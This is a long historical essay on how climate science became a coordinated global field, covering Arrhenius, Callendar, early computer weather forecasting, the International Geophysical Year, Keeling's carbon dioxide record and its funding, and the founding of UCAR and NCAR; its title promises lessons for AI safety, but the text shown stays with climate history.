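# How climate science became a coordinated global field, and what AI safety could copy from it

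## Climate research before it was a field

Climate science is the study of how the atmosphere, oceans, ice and land together produce long-run conditions at the Earth's surface, and how those conditions change. In 1950 it had no departments, society or journal of its own, and the few people interested in climatic change mostly worked alone. By 1990 research groups in many countries had begun to run the same experiments on their computer models, weather services and scientists were observing the globe through joint programmes, and the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) had given governments its first assessment of the evidence. Some researchers and officials now want to build something similar for the safety of artificial intelligence, and they usually cite the IPCC as their example.

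### Weather, climate and the greenhouse effect

Weather is the state of the air at one place over hours or days. Climate is the statistics of weather over decades, and until the middle of the 20th century most textbooks treated those statistics as fixed. In 1935 the International Meteorological Organization, an association of national weather services, adopted 1901 to 1930 as its "normal" period, and thirty years became the usual baseline for planning. Relying on such a baseline could lead to serious errors. *Climate Science as a Profession* (American Institute of Physics, 2025) describes firms contracted to build dams in central Africa in the 1950s that asked climatologists for the largest floods to expect, then had a "fifty-year flood" in each of the next three years. In a steady climate, with each year independent of the last, the chance of three such years in a row is one in 125,000.

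The greenhouse effect keeps the Earth's surface warm enough to live on. Sunlight passes easily through the air and heats the ground, which gives off the energy as infrared radiation. Nitrogen and oxygen, which make up most of the air, let infrared through. Water vapour and carbon dioxide absorb it, warm the air around them and send some of the energy back down. The rest moves upward until the air is thin enough for it to escape to space. Extra carbon dioxide raises the height at which this happens. The air there is colder and radiates less, so the planet takes in more energy than it loses, and everything below warms until the two balance again. Warmer air also holds more water vapour, which causes further warming. Scientists call this a positive feedback. Water cycles through the air in days while carbon dioxide stays for centuries, which is why the American Institute of Physics' *Simple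 Models of Climate Change* (2025) describes carbon dioxide as the "control knob" for water vapour.

Laboratory experiments can establish part of this. Around 1860, the physicist John Tyndall measured how strongly different gases absorb heat rays. It is harder to work out how much the Earth would warm, because that depends on clouds, winds, snow cover and ocean currents, which all affect one another, and there is no second Earth to use as a control. In 1939, a weather expert remarked that physics has two tools, experiment and mathematics, and that the first "is denied to the meteorologist". He had little faith in mathematics either, because any equations simple enough to solve left out too much.

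A committee of the US National Academy of Sciences similarly wrote in January 1958 that nobody could shrink the whole system of air, land and ocean to laboratory size. Its report is an appendix to the University Committee on Atmospheric Research's *Preliminary Plans for a National Institute for Atmospheric Research* (1959). The committee also described a problem with trying to control the weather that applies equally to warming. To know what an intervention did, one must first be able to calculate what would have happened without it.

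Studying warming therefore requires both models and global data. The most complete kind of model is the general circulation model (GCM), which uses a computer to step the physical equations of the whole atmosphere, and in later versions also the ocean, forward in time on a grid. Researchers often use it to estimate climate sensitivity, the eventual average warming of the Earth's surface after carbon dioxide in the air doubles. The data have to cover the globe for decades, both to give the model a starting point and to check its results. At mid-century, there were only fragments of a record for the three quarters of the planet under water and ice, and no computer could run such a model.

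### The state of the science around 1950

People who called themselves climatologists compiled averages for farmers choosing crops and engineers sizing dams. These users wanted to know the usual rainfall and the worst likely flood in one region, and they didn't need a theory of the whole planet. An advisory group told the US Weather Bureau in 1953 that its climatology was "exclusively a data collection and tabulation business". In universities, the subject usually sat in the geography department. The people who made the tables rarely asked why climates differ and hardly ever asked whether they change, but the tables proved indispensable later, when researchers needed a long record to test theories against.

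Meteorology had more people and prestige than climatology, but not much more physics. Forecasters compared the day's weather map with similar maps from the past, or relied on experience and rules of thumb. As late as 1957, one expert admitted that 24-hour forecasts had scarcely improved in thirty or forty years. Some meteorologists took a more mathematical approach. Carl-Gustaf Rossby, a Swede who had studied in Bergen with the founders of modern weather analysis, set up the first professional American programme at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in 1928 and a department at Chicago in 1942. The American Institute of Physics credits the Chicago department with training some 1,700 people in one-year wartime courses, and with the first systematic work anywhere on physical models of climate. But the armed services had mainly needed forecasters, and about 80 percent of the people they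 trained left the subject when the war ended.

The most reliable figures come from the Academy committee's report and describe 1958. About 90 percent of working American meteorologists were government employees, civilian or military; NSF NCAR, the national research centre that came out of the committee's work, gives the same proportion for mid-century. Meteorology had the smallest share of doctorates of any science and the largest share of people with no degree. A third of meteorologists were war veterans in the same five-year age band, and there were too few younger people in the profession. Spending on university research in the subject was less than $3 million a year. American universities awarded only 10 to 15 doctorates in it annually, according to the National Academies' *The Changing Context for Atmospheric Science*. In 1958 the University Committee on Atmospheric Research consulted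 about 150 research scientists, and its chairman estimated that they were perhaps half of everyone doing basic atmospheric research in the country. Very few of those 300 or so worked on long-term climate change.

The theory that carbon dioxide could change the climate was already half a century old by then. The Swedish chemist Svante Arrhenius had first quantified it in *On the Influence of Carbonic Acid in the Air upon the Temperature* (1896), while looking for the cause of the ice ages ("carbonic acid" was the period's name for carbon dioxide). He started from an American astronomer's measurements of heat from the full moon. Moonlight passes through more air when the moon is low, so he could compare readings at different angles to work out how much infrared a given quantity of carbon dioxide or water vapour absorbs. He then set up an energy balance, in which the ground and the air must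 each lose as much heat as they gain, and solved it for every ten degrees of latitude, for each season and for five levels of carbon dioxide. Finally, he repeated the calculation to account for the extra moisture that warmer air would hold. *Arrhenius' 1896 Model of the Greenhouse Effect in Context* (Crawford, 1997) cites an estimate of between 10,000 and 100,000 calculations, all done by hand over most of a year.

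A doubling of carbon dioxide came out at about 5 °C of warming near the equator and 6 °C at high latitudes. Arrhenius also noticed a regularity. Multiplying the gas by 1.5 added about 3.4 °C, and multiplying it by 1.5 again added about the same. In modern notation

ΔT = S × log₂(C / C₀)

where ΔT is the warming, C₀ and C are the old and new amounts of carbon dioxide, and S is the climate sensitivity. The form of the rule has lasted better than the numbers. As Crawford points out, the moon data supported only the calculations for 0.67 and 1.5 times the existing level, so the famous figure for doubling was an extrapolation, and a Swedish expert on the solar spectrum soon attacked both the data and the use of them. Nor did anyone in Stockholm see coal as a danger. A year's burning added about a thousandth to the carbon dioxide in the air, and the geologist Arvid Högbom, who supplied the carbon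 figures, thought that the weathering of rocks took up as much.

There was no research field to take up the idea. It had grown out of the fortnightly meetings of the Stockholm Physics Society, a discussion club of physicists, chemists, geologists and meteorologists whom Crawford describes as on leave from their home disciplines. None of them held a chair in the subject or taught courses in it. The society discussed the model for a few evenings without reaching a conclusion, then moved on to other questions. Interest in the model stayed minimal for the first half of the 20th century.

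The next serious attempt came in February 1938, when Guy Stewart Callendar, a British steam engineer who studied climate at home in his spare time, read a paper to the Royal Meteorological Society. *The artificial production of carbon dioxide and its influence on temperature* (Callendar, 1938) estimated that people had put 150 billion tons of carbon dioxide into the air in fifty years by burning fuel, and that three quarters of it was still there. By his calculation, this should be warming the world by 0.03 °C a decade, while thermometer records showed a rise of about 0.05 °C. *On increasing global temperatures* (Hawkins and Jones, 2013) compared the temperature series he had averaged by hand from 147 land stations with a modern one built from as many as two thousand. The two rise and fall closely together, with a year-to-year correlation of 0.81.

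Callendar's audience was unconvinced. Sir George Simpson, soon to be the society's president, called the match between carbon dioxide and temperature "rather a coincidence" and hinted that an outsider could not understand the atmosphere well enough to do the calculation, according to Nautilus magazine. The hint was snobbish, but the sceptics had a case. Archer and Pierrehumbert (2011), in *The Sky is Rising!*, judge that the human influence did not rise above natural variability until the 1970s, so the warming Callendar saw was probably mostly natural. His physics was also in some ways a step back from the 1896 calculation, since he held the temperature of the air fixed and left out the water vapour feedback. Land temperatures fell slightly after his paper and did not start rising again until about 1975, according to the Climate Lab Book, a research blog.

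Settling the argument would have required better measurements of how carbon dioxide absorbs infrared, a reliable record of the gas in the open air, an account of where the rest of it went, and a model that let the whole atmosphere respond. A physicist, a chemist, an oceanographer and a meteorologist might have managed this together. One of the paper's reviewers asked for more on the carbon cycle. Callendar replied that his notes on it were eight times as long as the rest of the paper, and that there was no room to print them.

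### What makes a field

A field in the full sense has five parts: trained people, steady money, shared tools and data, an agreed agenda, and a recognised public voice. These parts let people from different disciplines work on one problem, so a field need not be a discipline itself. Climate research never acquired the usual marks of a discipline, such as a department in every large university, and its members continued to train and work as meteorologists, oceanographers or geologists.

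Around 1950, the most obvious shortage was of trained people. How long funding lasted mattered as much as how much there was. In the autumn of 1957, federal spending ceilings ended a substantial number of university contracts in meteorology. The Academy committee thought the worst damage was to students, who could see how uncertain a research career would be.

Shared tools and data let research groups compare their results. Weather services had been able to compare surface readings since the 19th century, but oceanographers typically took measurements from research ships with home-built instruments, and pollen counts and glacier records came in still other forms. In 1961 an expert complained that standards differed so much between the sciences concerned with climate that comparison was "hardly possible".

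Nobody was in a position to set an agenda. An astrophysicist, a geochemist or a meteorologist might spend a year on some aspect of climate change and then go back to other work without hearing of the others. They did not read the same journals. The leading journal, Sweden's *Tellus*, carried only about a fifth of the climate change papers from 1940 to 1960 listed in the American Institute of Physics's historical bibliography. There was also no public voice, meaning a body whose statements governments and newspapers would accept as the view of the science as a whole. The closest equivalent in 1938 was the opinion of whichever eminent meteorologists were present when a claim was discussed.

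Two international bodies recur in the history of how these gaps closed. The World Meteorological Organization (WMO) is made up of governments, usually represented by the heads of their national weather services. It replaced the International Meteorological Organization in 1950 under a treaty. The International Council of Scientific Unions (ICSU), founded in 1931 and now part of the International Science Council, was made up of national academies and international unions for single sciences, such as the International Union of Geodesy and Geophysics.

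Governments own weather stations and can promise to run them, to a common standard, for decades. Their delegates also carry instructions, and a government can refuse. A council of scientists can choose a question because it is interesting and invite whoever is best at it, but it has no stations or satellites and very little money. A programme to observe and model the whole atmosphere needed what each of them had, and from the 1960s the two bodies sponsored such programmes together. The main institutions arrived in this order:

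| Year | Institution | Who stood behind it |
|---|---|---|
| 1956 | Committee on Meteorology | US National Academy of Sciences |
| 1957–58 | International Geophysical Year | ICSU |
| 1959 | University Corporation for Atmospheric Research (UCAR) | American universities |
| 1960 | National Center for Atmospheric Research (NCAR) | UCAR, with money from the US National Science Foundation |
| 1967 | Global Atmospheric Research Program (GARP) | WMO and ICSU |
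| 1980 | World Climate Research Programme (WCRP) | WMO and ICSU |
| 1988 | Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) | WMO and the United Nations Environment Programme |
| 1990 | First IPCC assessment | Governments and scientists in the IPCC |

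## Military money, computer forecasts and the carbon dioxide record, 1945 to 1965

The first large sums for atmospheric research came from funders with priorities other than climate. In the United States, the armed services and related agencies wanted weather forecasts, knowledge of the upper atmosphere and predictions of where radioactive dust would fall. People who studied climatic change relied largely on money left over from this work.

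### Why the armed services paid

At the Potsdam conference in 1945, Harry Truman pressed Stalin to allow American weather stations in Siberia. The United States was planning to invade Japan that winter, and the Normandy landings had shown the value of good weather data when Allied forecasters spotted a break in the storms that the Germans did not expect. Stalin grudgingly agreed, but Japan surrendered before the Americans could set up any stations, according to the American Institute of Physics' *International Cooperation* (2026).

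After the war, the military still needed to understand the atmosphere. Aircraft were flying higher and farther, through winds that no ground station measured. Wind also spread fallout from bomb tests, and in 1948 the US Weather Bureau created a unit to help the Atomic Energy Commission track it. Missile designers had to know the density of the air their rockets would pass through, and radio engineers were interested in the electrically charged layers above it. According to the American Institute of Physics, the Navy and Air Force employed many hundreds of meteorologists and also paid university researchers whose studies might one day improve forecasts. Some of those researchers suggested that people might also learn to change the climate deliberately, perhaps as a weapon.

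### The Princeton forecasts

In 1946 the mathematician John von Neumann, who was building an electronic computer at the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, asked the US Navy to pay for a group of meteorologists to use it. He argued that physicists already knew the laws that govern moving air, and that only the amount of arithmetic had kept anyone from forecasting with them. Weather would also be a hard test for the machine, because its equations are non-linear, like those for the shock waves that bomb designers studied. He added that a computer able to forecast the weather could also calculate the effect of interfering with it, which would be a first step towards controlling it. The Navy agreed, and the Meteorology Project began that summer.

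Its method, numerical weather prediction, means solving the equations of air motion from measured starting conditions. The English scientist Lewis Fry Richardson had tried this by hand in a book of 1922. His calculation for one place in Germany had the air pressure changing by 145 millibars in six hours, on a day when the barometer there hardly moved. The trouble was that the full equations describe sound waves and gravity waves (ripples in the air, like those on a pond) as well as weather, and small errors in the measured winds turn into enormous false waves. Fast waves also make the calculation slow. It breaks down if a wave can cross more than about one grid space in a single step, so the time step Δt has to satisfy, roughly,

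Δt < Δx / c

where Δx is the distance between grid points and c is the speed of the fastest wave. With points 736 km apart, a gravity wave moving at 300 metres a second allows steps of about 40 minutes. A wind of 50 metres a second would allow four hours.

Jule Charney, a young American meteorologist who took over the Princeton group in 1948, found a way to leave the fast waves out. On large scales, the push of the air from high to low pressure almost balances the deflection caused by the Earth's rotation. If one assumes that the wind always stays close to this balance, sound and gravity waves disappear from the mathematics and the slow weather patterns remain. For the first trial, the group simplified further and treated the atmosphere as a single sheet of air about 5.5 km up. That left one equation:

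D(ζ + f) / Dt = 0

Here ζ is the spin of a parcel of air relative to the ground, f is the spin it has from the Earth's rotation at its latitude, and D/Dt is the rate of change following the parcel. The sum of ζ and f stays constant. Air that drifts north in the northern hemisphere gains f, so it must lose ζ, and this exchange governs the large waves in the westerly winds. The computer started from a map of the pressure pattern, worked out the spin at every grid point, calculated how the wind would move that spin over an hour or more, converted the result back into a map, and repeated the steps from the new map.

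In March and April 1950 the group ran the calculation on ENIAC, a computer in Maryland that the Army had ordered for artillery tables. Working around the clock for about five weeks, they produced four 24-hour forecasts for North America, all for days in early 1949 so that the results could be compared with the actual weather. Each forecast took about 24 hours to compute, much of it spent handling punched cards. One was poor and another was surprisingly good. None predicted rain or temperature at the ground. The model also treated the atmosphere as a single sheet of air, so it could not produce new storms, which get their energy from warm air rising past cold. Heymann (2025), in *Science diplomacy and politics*, calls the 1950 experiments a major achievement, which is fair as a judgment of the method, although forecasters could not yet have used the results.

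The sponsors still moved quickly. In July 1954 the Weather Bureau, the Air Force and the Navy set up the Joint Numerical Weather Prediction Unit, which served civil and military users with one computer and one staff, and it began issuing routine forecasts in 1955. A Swedish group under Rossby had started a few months earlier, working with the Swedish air force. For the first few years the American unit's charts were no better than those an experienced forecaster drew by hand, and the early multi-layer models did worse than the single-layer model. No university department could have paid for the computer and staff while it waited for the forecasts to improve. In 1956 Norman Phillips of the Princeton group put the same equations to another use, running them for weeks of simulated time to see whether a climate would emerge.

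### Did anyone believe in weather control?

Heymann writes that leading meteorologists used the arrival of computers and military money to sell both prediction and ways to modify weather and climate, "although few meteorologists seriously believed in it". The claim about their beliefs is hard to test because archives preserve proposals more often than private doubts.

Some of the people who promised control of the weather and climate clearly believed in it. Irving Langmuir, a Nobel laureate in chemistry at General Electric, worked on military cloud-seeding trials from 1947 and became convinced that silver iodide released in New Mexico was altering rainfall far to the east. The mathematician John von Neumann wrote in *Fortune* magazine in 1955 that people would probably be able to change the climate deliberately within decades, and he worried about the use of such changes in war. But neither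 man was a meteorologist by training, and the Weather Bureau's own scientists disputed Langmuir's results for years.

Meteorologists tended to word the promise of weather control more carefully. In early 1961 the physicist Bruno Rossi, an adviser to President Kennedy's science office, asked Charney for ideas for scientific cooperation with other countries. Charney brought in Thomas Malone, the president of the American Meteorological Society. By Malone's later account, the discussion wandered until it reached human intervention in the weather, and Rossi saw at once that this would justify a joint programme. Heymann warns that no other record can confirm this personal account. The report that Charney and Malone then wrote put research on global weather first. Control appeared at the end, where the report referred to "a rational point of departure for investigating the feasibility" of large-scale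 modification. This wording did not commit Charney and Malone to believing that control would work. Kennedy later told the United Nations that weather control was an eventual aim.

So the claim probably holds for meteorologists, though not for the chemist and the mathematician who did some of the most effective selling. The Academy committee pointed out in 1958 that control depended on prediction, so a sceptic could take the money and do the work in good conscience.

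### Did the patrons distort the science?

Historians disagree about how this money affected research. Paul Forman argued in 1987 that military support had turned American physicists towards techniques and devices, though they still believed they chose their own problems. Naomi Oreskes made a related case for oceanography in *Science on a Mission* (2021). She argued that oceanographers learned a great deal about the sea as a place to hide and hunt submarines, because the Navy wanted to know about that, and neglected it as a habitat for marine life. Daniel Kevles replied to Forman in 1990 that patrons have always influenced what physicists do, so there was no pure agenda for the military to corrupt.

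The American Institute of Physics' *Money for Keeling* (2024) is closer to Kevles. In the 1950s geophysics was small enough for its leaders to know everyone, and officials at agencies like the Office of Naval Research could hand out funds "like Renaissance Princes" to people they trusted. Recipients sometimes spent the money on something else, and the officials seldom minded. *Money for Keeling* estimates that military needs and national prestige motivated roughly half of American research in the period. The rest was motivated by interests such as agriculture, air pollution control and academic curiosity.

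Both sides can find support in the atmospheric sciences, but the evidence for distortion is much stronger on the choice of subjects than on the findings. The Princeton group published its forecasts openly, in a Swedish journal, and the Navy does not seem to have told Charney which approximations to use. But forecasting and fallout research had offices and budgets, while an official report in 1957 still described climatology at the Weather Bureau as a mere subsidiary of forecasting. No agency in 1955 had a good reason of its own to pay for research on carbon dioxide and climate. A scientist who wanted to do it had to find a patron who was funding a related subject and hope the patron would accept the difference.

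### The International Geophysical Year

The International Geophysical Year, which ran from July 1957 to December 1958, greatly increased the supply of such money. A small group of scientists had proposed it to coordinate observations across all of geophysics and, as the American Institute of Physics notes, to persuade governments to spend an extra billion dollars or so. ICSU, the international council of scientific bodies, ran it through a special committee that settled a common programme in eleven fields, with agreed methods and set days for intensive observation. Each country formed a national committee and paid for its own part. There was no large central fund, and nobody could give a country orders. Sixty-seven nations took part, by the count Heymann uses, with several thousand scientists.

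The committee also decided in advance what would happen to the data. Participants agreed to send copies of their observations to World Data Centers. Center A was in the United States, Center B was in the Soviet Union, and Center C was a group of collections in western Europe, Japan and Australia. Each center was supposed to hold a complete set and provide copies to any scientist for about the cost of making them. Duplication guarded against fire and loss, and it prevented either superpower from withholding the results.

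Cold War rivalry helped to fund the International Geophysical Year. American and Soviet officials expected it to bring prestige, data of military value and information about what the other side was doing. Both countries launched satellites during the year as officially cooperative experiments, though the rockets had more to do with missiles and spying. The American Institute of Physics considers it an open question whether governments in a calmer world would have spent so much on studying air and seawater. The clearest success was in Antarctica, where countries with rival territorial claims set their disputes aside for the duration. The United States built a station at the South Pole, the Soviet Union built one deep in the interior, and a 1959 treaty made the truce permanent.

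In other cases, politics prevented cooperation. The People's Republic of China withdrew because the organisers had admitted Taiwan, which removed a large part of Asia from the network. Secrecy around rockets also hindered research. Sputnik 2 carried a radiation counter, and a group in Australia recorded its signals on the part of the orbit where Soviet stations could not receive them. The Soviets would not release the code needed to read the signals, and the Australians would not hand over the recordings without it. The American physicist James Van Allen discovered the Earth's radiation belts a few months later.

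The International Geophysical Year had mixed results for climate science. Its official reports barely mentioned computer modelling, and only one station reported high-altitude winds across a stretch of the South Pacific spanning a seventh of the Earth's circumference. Modellers would need a much denser network. But drilling began in the Greenland ice, which later provided a record of past climates, and a chemist under thirty received a small part of the budget to measure carbon dioxide.

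### Keeling's measurements

Charles David Keeling started measuring carbon dioxide in the air in the mid-1950s as a postdoctoral researcher at the California Institute of Technology. A network of 15 stations in Scandinavia was also measuring it, but its readings varied from day to day as air arrived from forests or factories, and one expert called the prospect of a reliable figure "almost hopeless". Keeling built a far more accurate instrument from a design in a 1916 paper and took it to wild places around California. Away from towns and vegetation, he almost always found the same value, about 310 parts per million. This showed that there was a background level, which scientists could monitor for change.

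Two senior scientists saw uses for this. Roger Revelle, director of the Scripps Institution of Oceanography in California, had in mind a survey of air and sea that others could repeat ten or twenty years later. Harry Wexler, head of research at the Weather Bureau, suggested continuous measurement at two new stations, one in Antarctica and the other high on Mauna Loa, a volcano in Hawaii surrounded by thousands of miles of ocean. Keeling went to work for Revelle and persuaded Wexler to buy infrared gas analysers. Manufacturers had developed these for industrial plants, and most of Keeling's seniors thought them needlessly expensive.

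The first carbon dioxide reading at Mauna Loa, in 1958, was 313 parts per million. The values then drifted, causing alarm, and power failures stopped the instrument for weeks at a time. The drift came from the yearly growth and decay of plants in the northern hemisphere. By 1960 Keeling had reported a steady rise in addition to this seasonal cycle, and by 1965 he and his colleagues had found that carbon dioxide was accumulating at about half the rate industry produced it. In 1938 Callendar had estimated three quarters of that rate, without a record of this quality.

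Carbon dioxide rises only slightly from one year to the next, so measuring the rise depends on careful calibration. *The Mauna Loa Carbon Dioxide Record* (Sundquist and Keeling, 2009) describes a chain of reference gases in which technicians compared each working tank with a better one dozens of times, and compared some of the best at least 150 times with gases that Keeling had measured absolutely. The person taking samples at the South Pole had to hold his breath and walk ten steps into the wind. In the early 1970s, the group still discovered that its reference gases, which were mixtures with nitrogen, made the analysers read low in ordinary air. It had to raise the whole record by 2.5 to 4 parts per million, equal to several years of the rise at that time. Most conclusions survived because they rested on differences between readings.

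### Who paid for the record

Few of the sponsors were paying for a study of global warming. The American Institute of Physics and Sundquist and Keeling together allow one to follow the money:

| Period | Main source | What the source was paying for |
|---|---|---|
| 1954–56 | Southern California Air Pollution Foundation, which car and oil companies had created | Smog |
| Mid-1950s | Atomic Energy Commission | Isotopes in the air |
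| 1956–58 | Weather Bureau and the International Geophysical Year | A geophysical survey |
| From about 1959 | National Science Foundation | Basic research, in grants of two or three years |
| From 1973 | National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA), which ran the observatory | "Inadvertent climate modification" |
| From 1981 | Department of Energy | Effects of energy use |
| 1982 | Electric Power Research Institute | The power industry's interest in the greenhouse effect |

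The first rescue of the carbon dioxide record came in November 1958, when the geophysical year's funds were running out. Hans Suess, a chemist who worked with Revelle, gave up about $10,000 that the programme had set aside for his own carbon-14 studies, knowing that the Atomic Energy Commission would always support work on radioactive isotopes. This informal patronage served climate science very well, but it depended on two senior men happening to care about the work.

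By 1963 Congress had cut the budget, the Weather Bureau had stopped paying for research that did not bear directly on forecasting, and Keeling had given up continuous measurement in Antarctica. Officials told the staff on Mauna Loa that their station would probably close. The analyser there broke down in the spring of 1964, when there were too few people to look after it, leaving a permanent gap in the record. Keeling used the breakdown to argue for a full-time technician. The programme needed roughly $100,000 a year, and the National Science Foundation eventually provided enough for it to continue.

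The record's success created a new threat to Charles David Keeling's programme. In 1965 a presidential advisory panel recommended that the Weather Bureau "and its collaborators" go on measuring carbon dioxide for decades. Within weeks Lester Machta, a Bureau manager, had invited a Swedish expert to help start a government programme, in a letter that left out the collaborators. Machta told Keeling that creative scientists should be free for other problems. Sundquist and Ralph Keeling consider this a false division between research and routine, and the nitrogen error supports them, since it took a curious scientist to find it. But they are not neutral, because Ralph Keeling is Charles David Keeling's son and took over the programme when his father died in 2005. Machta also worried, reasonably, that a record meant to last for generations depended on one man's continued interest.

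The National Science Foundation existed to fund discoveries and told Keeling it would not pay for "routine monitoring" for ever. One sponsor demanded two discoveries a year from the data. The 2009 history attributes this demand to the Department of Energy's support, while *How the dismantling of NOAA threatens the Keeling Curve* (Morgan and Keeling, 2025) attributes it to a manager at the National Science Foundation. Disputes over funding continued after the curve became famous. In Scientific American's *Uncertain Future for Iconic "Keeling Curve" CO2 Measurements*, Ralph Keeling described running the programme on about $350,000 a year, half its former income, after the foundation stopped paying. In 2013 he asked the public for donations to cover salaries.

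NOAA had meanwhile built its own network, which now has more than 50 stations, compared with a dozen for Scripps. In 1995 it took over from Scripps in supplying calibration gases to the rest of the world. It also gives Scripps an annual grant, collects samples for it and runs the Mauna Loa observatory. The Trump administration's budget proposal for 2026 would have closed the observatory. ABC 17 News (2025) reported that Scripps might then have found other money to stay on the mountain, or moved its instruments elsewhere in Hawaii and accepted a break in the record. Private supporters, including the philanthropic organisation Schmidt Sciences, already pay part of the cost.

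Ralph Keeling told Hawaiʻi Public Radio (2025) that this threat was worse than the one in 1963. The National Science Foundation had been there to help when the Weather Bureau withdrew, but now the foundation, NASA and NOAA all faced cuts together. Having several funders protects a record only if they are unlikely to fail at the same time, and all of these depend on one federal budget. The instruments were still running in the spring of 2026. UC San Diego's *Annual Carbon Dioxide Peak Reaches 432 Parts per Million* (2026) reported that Scripps measured an average of 432.0 parts per million for May, and that NOAA, measuring separately on the same mountain, found 432.3. Scientific American's *Carbon dioxide levels in the atmosphere just hit a ‘depressing’ new record* (2026) reported that the administration had by then proposed cutting the observatory's funding again, for the fiscal year that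 began in October 2026.

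## Universities found a national laboratory: UCAR and NCAR

In the mid-1950s, an American university meteorologist who needed research aircraft or years of time on a large computer had to find a government office with its own reasons to pay for them. By the summer of 1960, a group of universities had set up the National Center for Atmospheric Research (NCAR) in Boulder, Colorado, as a shared laboratory to provide these resources. Their consortium, the University Corporation for Atmospheric Research (UCAR), still runs it for the National Science Foundation. *The University Corporation for Atmospheric Research* (Hallgren, 1974) is the fullest account of its first decade. UCAR's trustees commissioned the history, but it draws on minutes and letters that record the disputes as well as the votes.

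### From a committee to a corporation

Early in 1956 Detlev Bronk, president of the National Academy of Sciences, appointed a Committee on Meteorology to find ways to "increase our understanding and control of the atmosphere". Its chairmen were Carl-Gustaf Rossby and Lloyd Berkner, a physicist who had helped start the International Geophysical Year. Its members included Jule Charney and John von Neumann, from the Princeton forecasting project, and the nuclear physicist Edward Teller. After Rossby and von Neumann died in 1957, six of the nine remaining members were from outside meteorology.

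Besides the shortage of trained people, the committee's report of January 1958 criticised how research was funded. Support was unstable and split among too many small projects, and government funding often worked against basic research. The big problems also needed several sciences at once and large-scale equipment. The committee therefore recommended raising support for basic research by 50 to 100 percent. It also proposed a national institute, to be run by a corporation of universities under contract to the National Science Foundation.

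Scientists and officials who met in New York that month endorsed both proposals. They worried that the military would come to dominate meteorology, and they accepted that an institute might at first take staff from the universities. Only Columbus Iselin of the Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution objected, saying it was unwise to push ahead then. Four weeks later the heads of the main meteorology departments met in Los Angeles and formed the University Committee on Atmospheric Research, under Henry Houghton of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Fourteen universities soon had members on the committee.

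These members disagreed about whether the institute should be a set of machines for visitors to use or a home for thinkers, like the Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton, and they were not sure one institute could be both. They also disagreed about its size. Under an early draft, 300 people would work there within five years. Houghton thought this would strip the universities of meteorologists, so the planners cut the figure to 200 and pointed out that many would be engineers and technicians.

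In July 1958 the fourteen universities agreed to form a corporation, with a membership fee of $2,500 each. Thomas Malone, who ran research at an insurance company, led the planning and organised seventeen small conferences on subjects such as cloud physics and atmospheric chemistry. This work led to the planning report of February 1959, which became known as the Blue Book.

The University Committee on Atmospheric Research argued in the Blue Book that the atmosphere was a global problem and had to be studied on a similar scale. It said that no single university could properly maintain the necessary aircraft and computers, or assemble enough physicists, chemists and mathematicians around one question, but that a shared institute could do so without distorting any one university's programme. The plan called for nine aircraft, a large computer, radars, workshops and a library. It put the staff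 at 550, nearly three times the figure that had reassured Houghton ten months earlier, with 108 scientists, 206 technical and professional staff and 236 support staff. About half the staff would be visitors.

The planners expected to spend $33 million on buildings and equipment over six years and $38 million on running costs, with the yearly budget reaching $14 million to $15 million by 1965. Even $14 million was more than four times the yearly cost of all meteorological research at American universities at the time. A department head might support the institute and still fear it because of its size.

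### A smaller start than the universities wanted

Houghton and his colleagues incorporated UCAR in Delaware on 16 March 1959, with thirteen universities as its first members. Two months later a committee of the House of Representatives cut the institute's $500,000 from the budget. Houghton asked the trustees to lobby the Senate, which restored the money.

The sponsor, the National Science Foundation, was harder to persuade. In September 1959 its governing body, the National Science Board, approved up to $500,000 for a small group to plan and coordinate research. The board did not have a central institute in mind, and some members would have preferred to spend the money on university departments. UCAR's trustees concluded that nothing basic had changed. They rewrote the proposal with more about research and less about large facilities. They also replaced "National Institute" with "University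 Center" to make the idea easier to accept, though "National" was back in the name within about a year.

The trustees' first choice for director was the physicist James Van Allen, who declined in November 1959. They then turned to Walter Orr Roberts, a solar astronomer who ran the High Altitude Observatory in Boulder. In March 1960 UCAR's executive committee decided Roberts was the best candidate, although some of his views conflicted with its own. It sent a delegation to find out whether his "philosophy and viewpoints can be altered".

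After a long discussion, the delegates reported basic agreement that the centre would be a strong laboratory with its own research and permanent staff, not merely a convenience for the universities. In June 1958 the university committee had wanted most of the centre's scientists to be temporary or "quasi-permanent", so the trustees may have changed their position at least as much as Roberts did. He also wanted to stay in Boulder and bring his observatory with him. The trustees had been considering four regions, including Colorado, New York and North Carolina, but after appointing him in April they looked for sites only around Boulder.

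UCAR and the National Science Foundation signed their contract on 20 June 1960. An early draft had appeared to make UCAR little more than an adviser, and its trustees had responded with six pages of points to negotiate.

### Who owned it and who used it

Each member university appointed two trustees, a scientist and an administrator, and the board could add up to five people from outside. The trustees chose the director, and their executive committee had to approve the director's scientific appointments. The foundation provided the money and had to approve many individual decisions, even the choice of business manager. Under a second contract in 1966, the foundation approved general policies more than specific actions.

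The trustees wanted UCAR to own NCAR's site, but the foundation insisted on full title because it thought Congress would be much less willing to pay for buildings on land the government did not own. Colorado's legislature voted $250,000 to buy the site for the foundation. Under the planned terms, the land would return to the state if anyone used it for anything other than atmospheric research by UCAR and NCAR.

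The merger with Roberts's observatory at the end of 1961 brought UCAR a research group of 58 people, 14 of them with doctorates. Legally, the observatory took over UCAR, because the observatory already had tax-exempt status and held gifts that it might not have been free to pass on. The lawyers renamed the observatory UCAR, gave it the assets of the original UCAR, a Delaware corporation, and dissolved that corporation.

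Before NCAR built a shared facility, it usually asked a group of outside scientists whether the country needed one and what part NCAR should play. A second outside panel then advised on how to run it. NCAR started operating research aircraft through this process. NCAR's balloon station at Palestine, Texas, launched 83 flights in its first full year, 68 for science and the rest for tests.

NCAR originally planned its computer for its own staff, and in 1962 its advisers recommended a $6.75 million Control Data 6600. In 1963, a panel of the President's Science Advisory Committee decided that NCAR did not have enough computing expertise or suitable research to justify such a machine unless outsiders used it too. NCAR leased a smaller computer, opened it to other institutions, and installed a 6600 in May 1966. If the panel had approved the original plan, universities might have waited longer for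 access.

At first, most visitors came for the summer. From 1964, a programme for recent PhDs offered about a year of lectures and independent research. It had three fellows in its first year and ten by 1966–67. Graduate students could take summer courses in research flying and computing. Under a 1965 scheme, NCAR scientists could also hold three-year university appointments and spend at least one full semester teaching or working at the university. NCAR paid half their salary for that time.

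### The early quarrels

In July 1958, before the institute existed, Houghton wrote to the Secretaries of Defense and Commerce to protect the universities' funding. He asked them not to concentrate their research funds in the institute, and they assured him that they would keep supporting other institutions. Competition for staff was a more immediate problem. By 1961 NCAR's recruiting had annoyed several department heads, and the exchange schemes were partly meant to make up for it.

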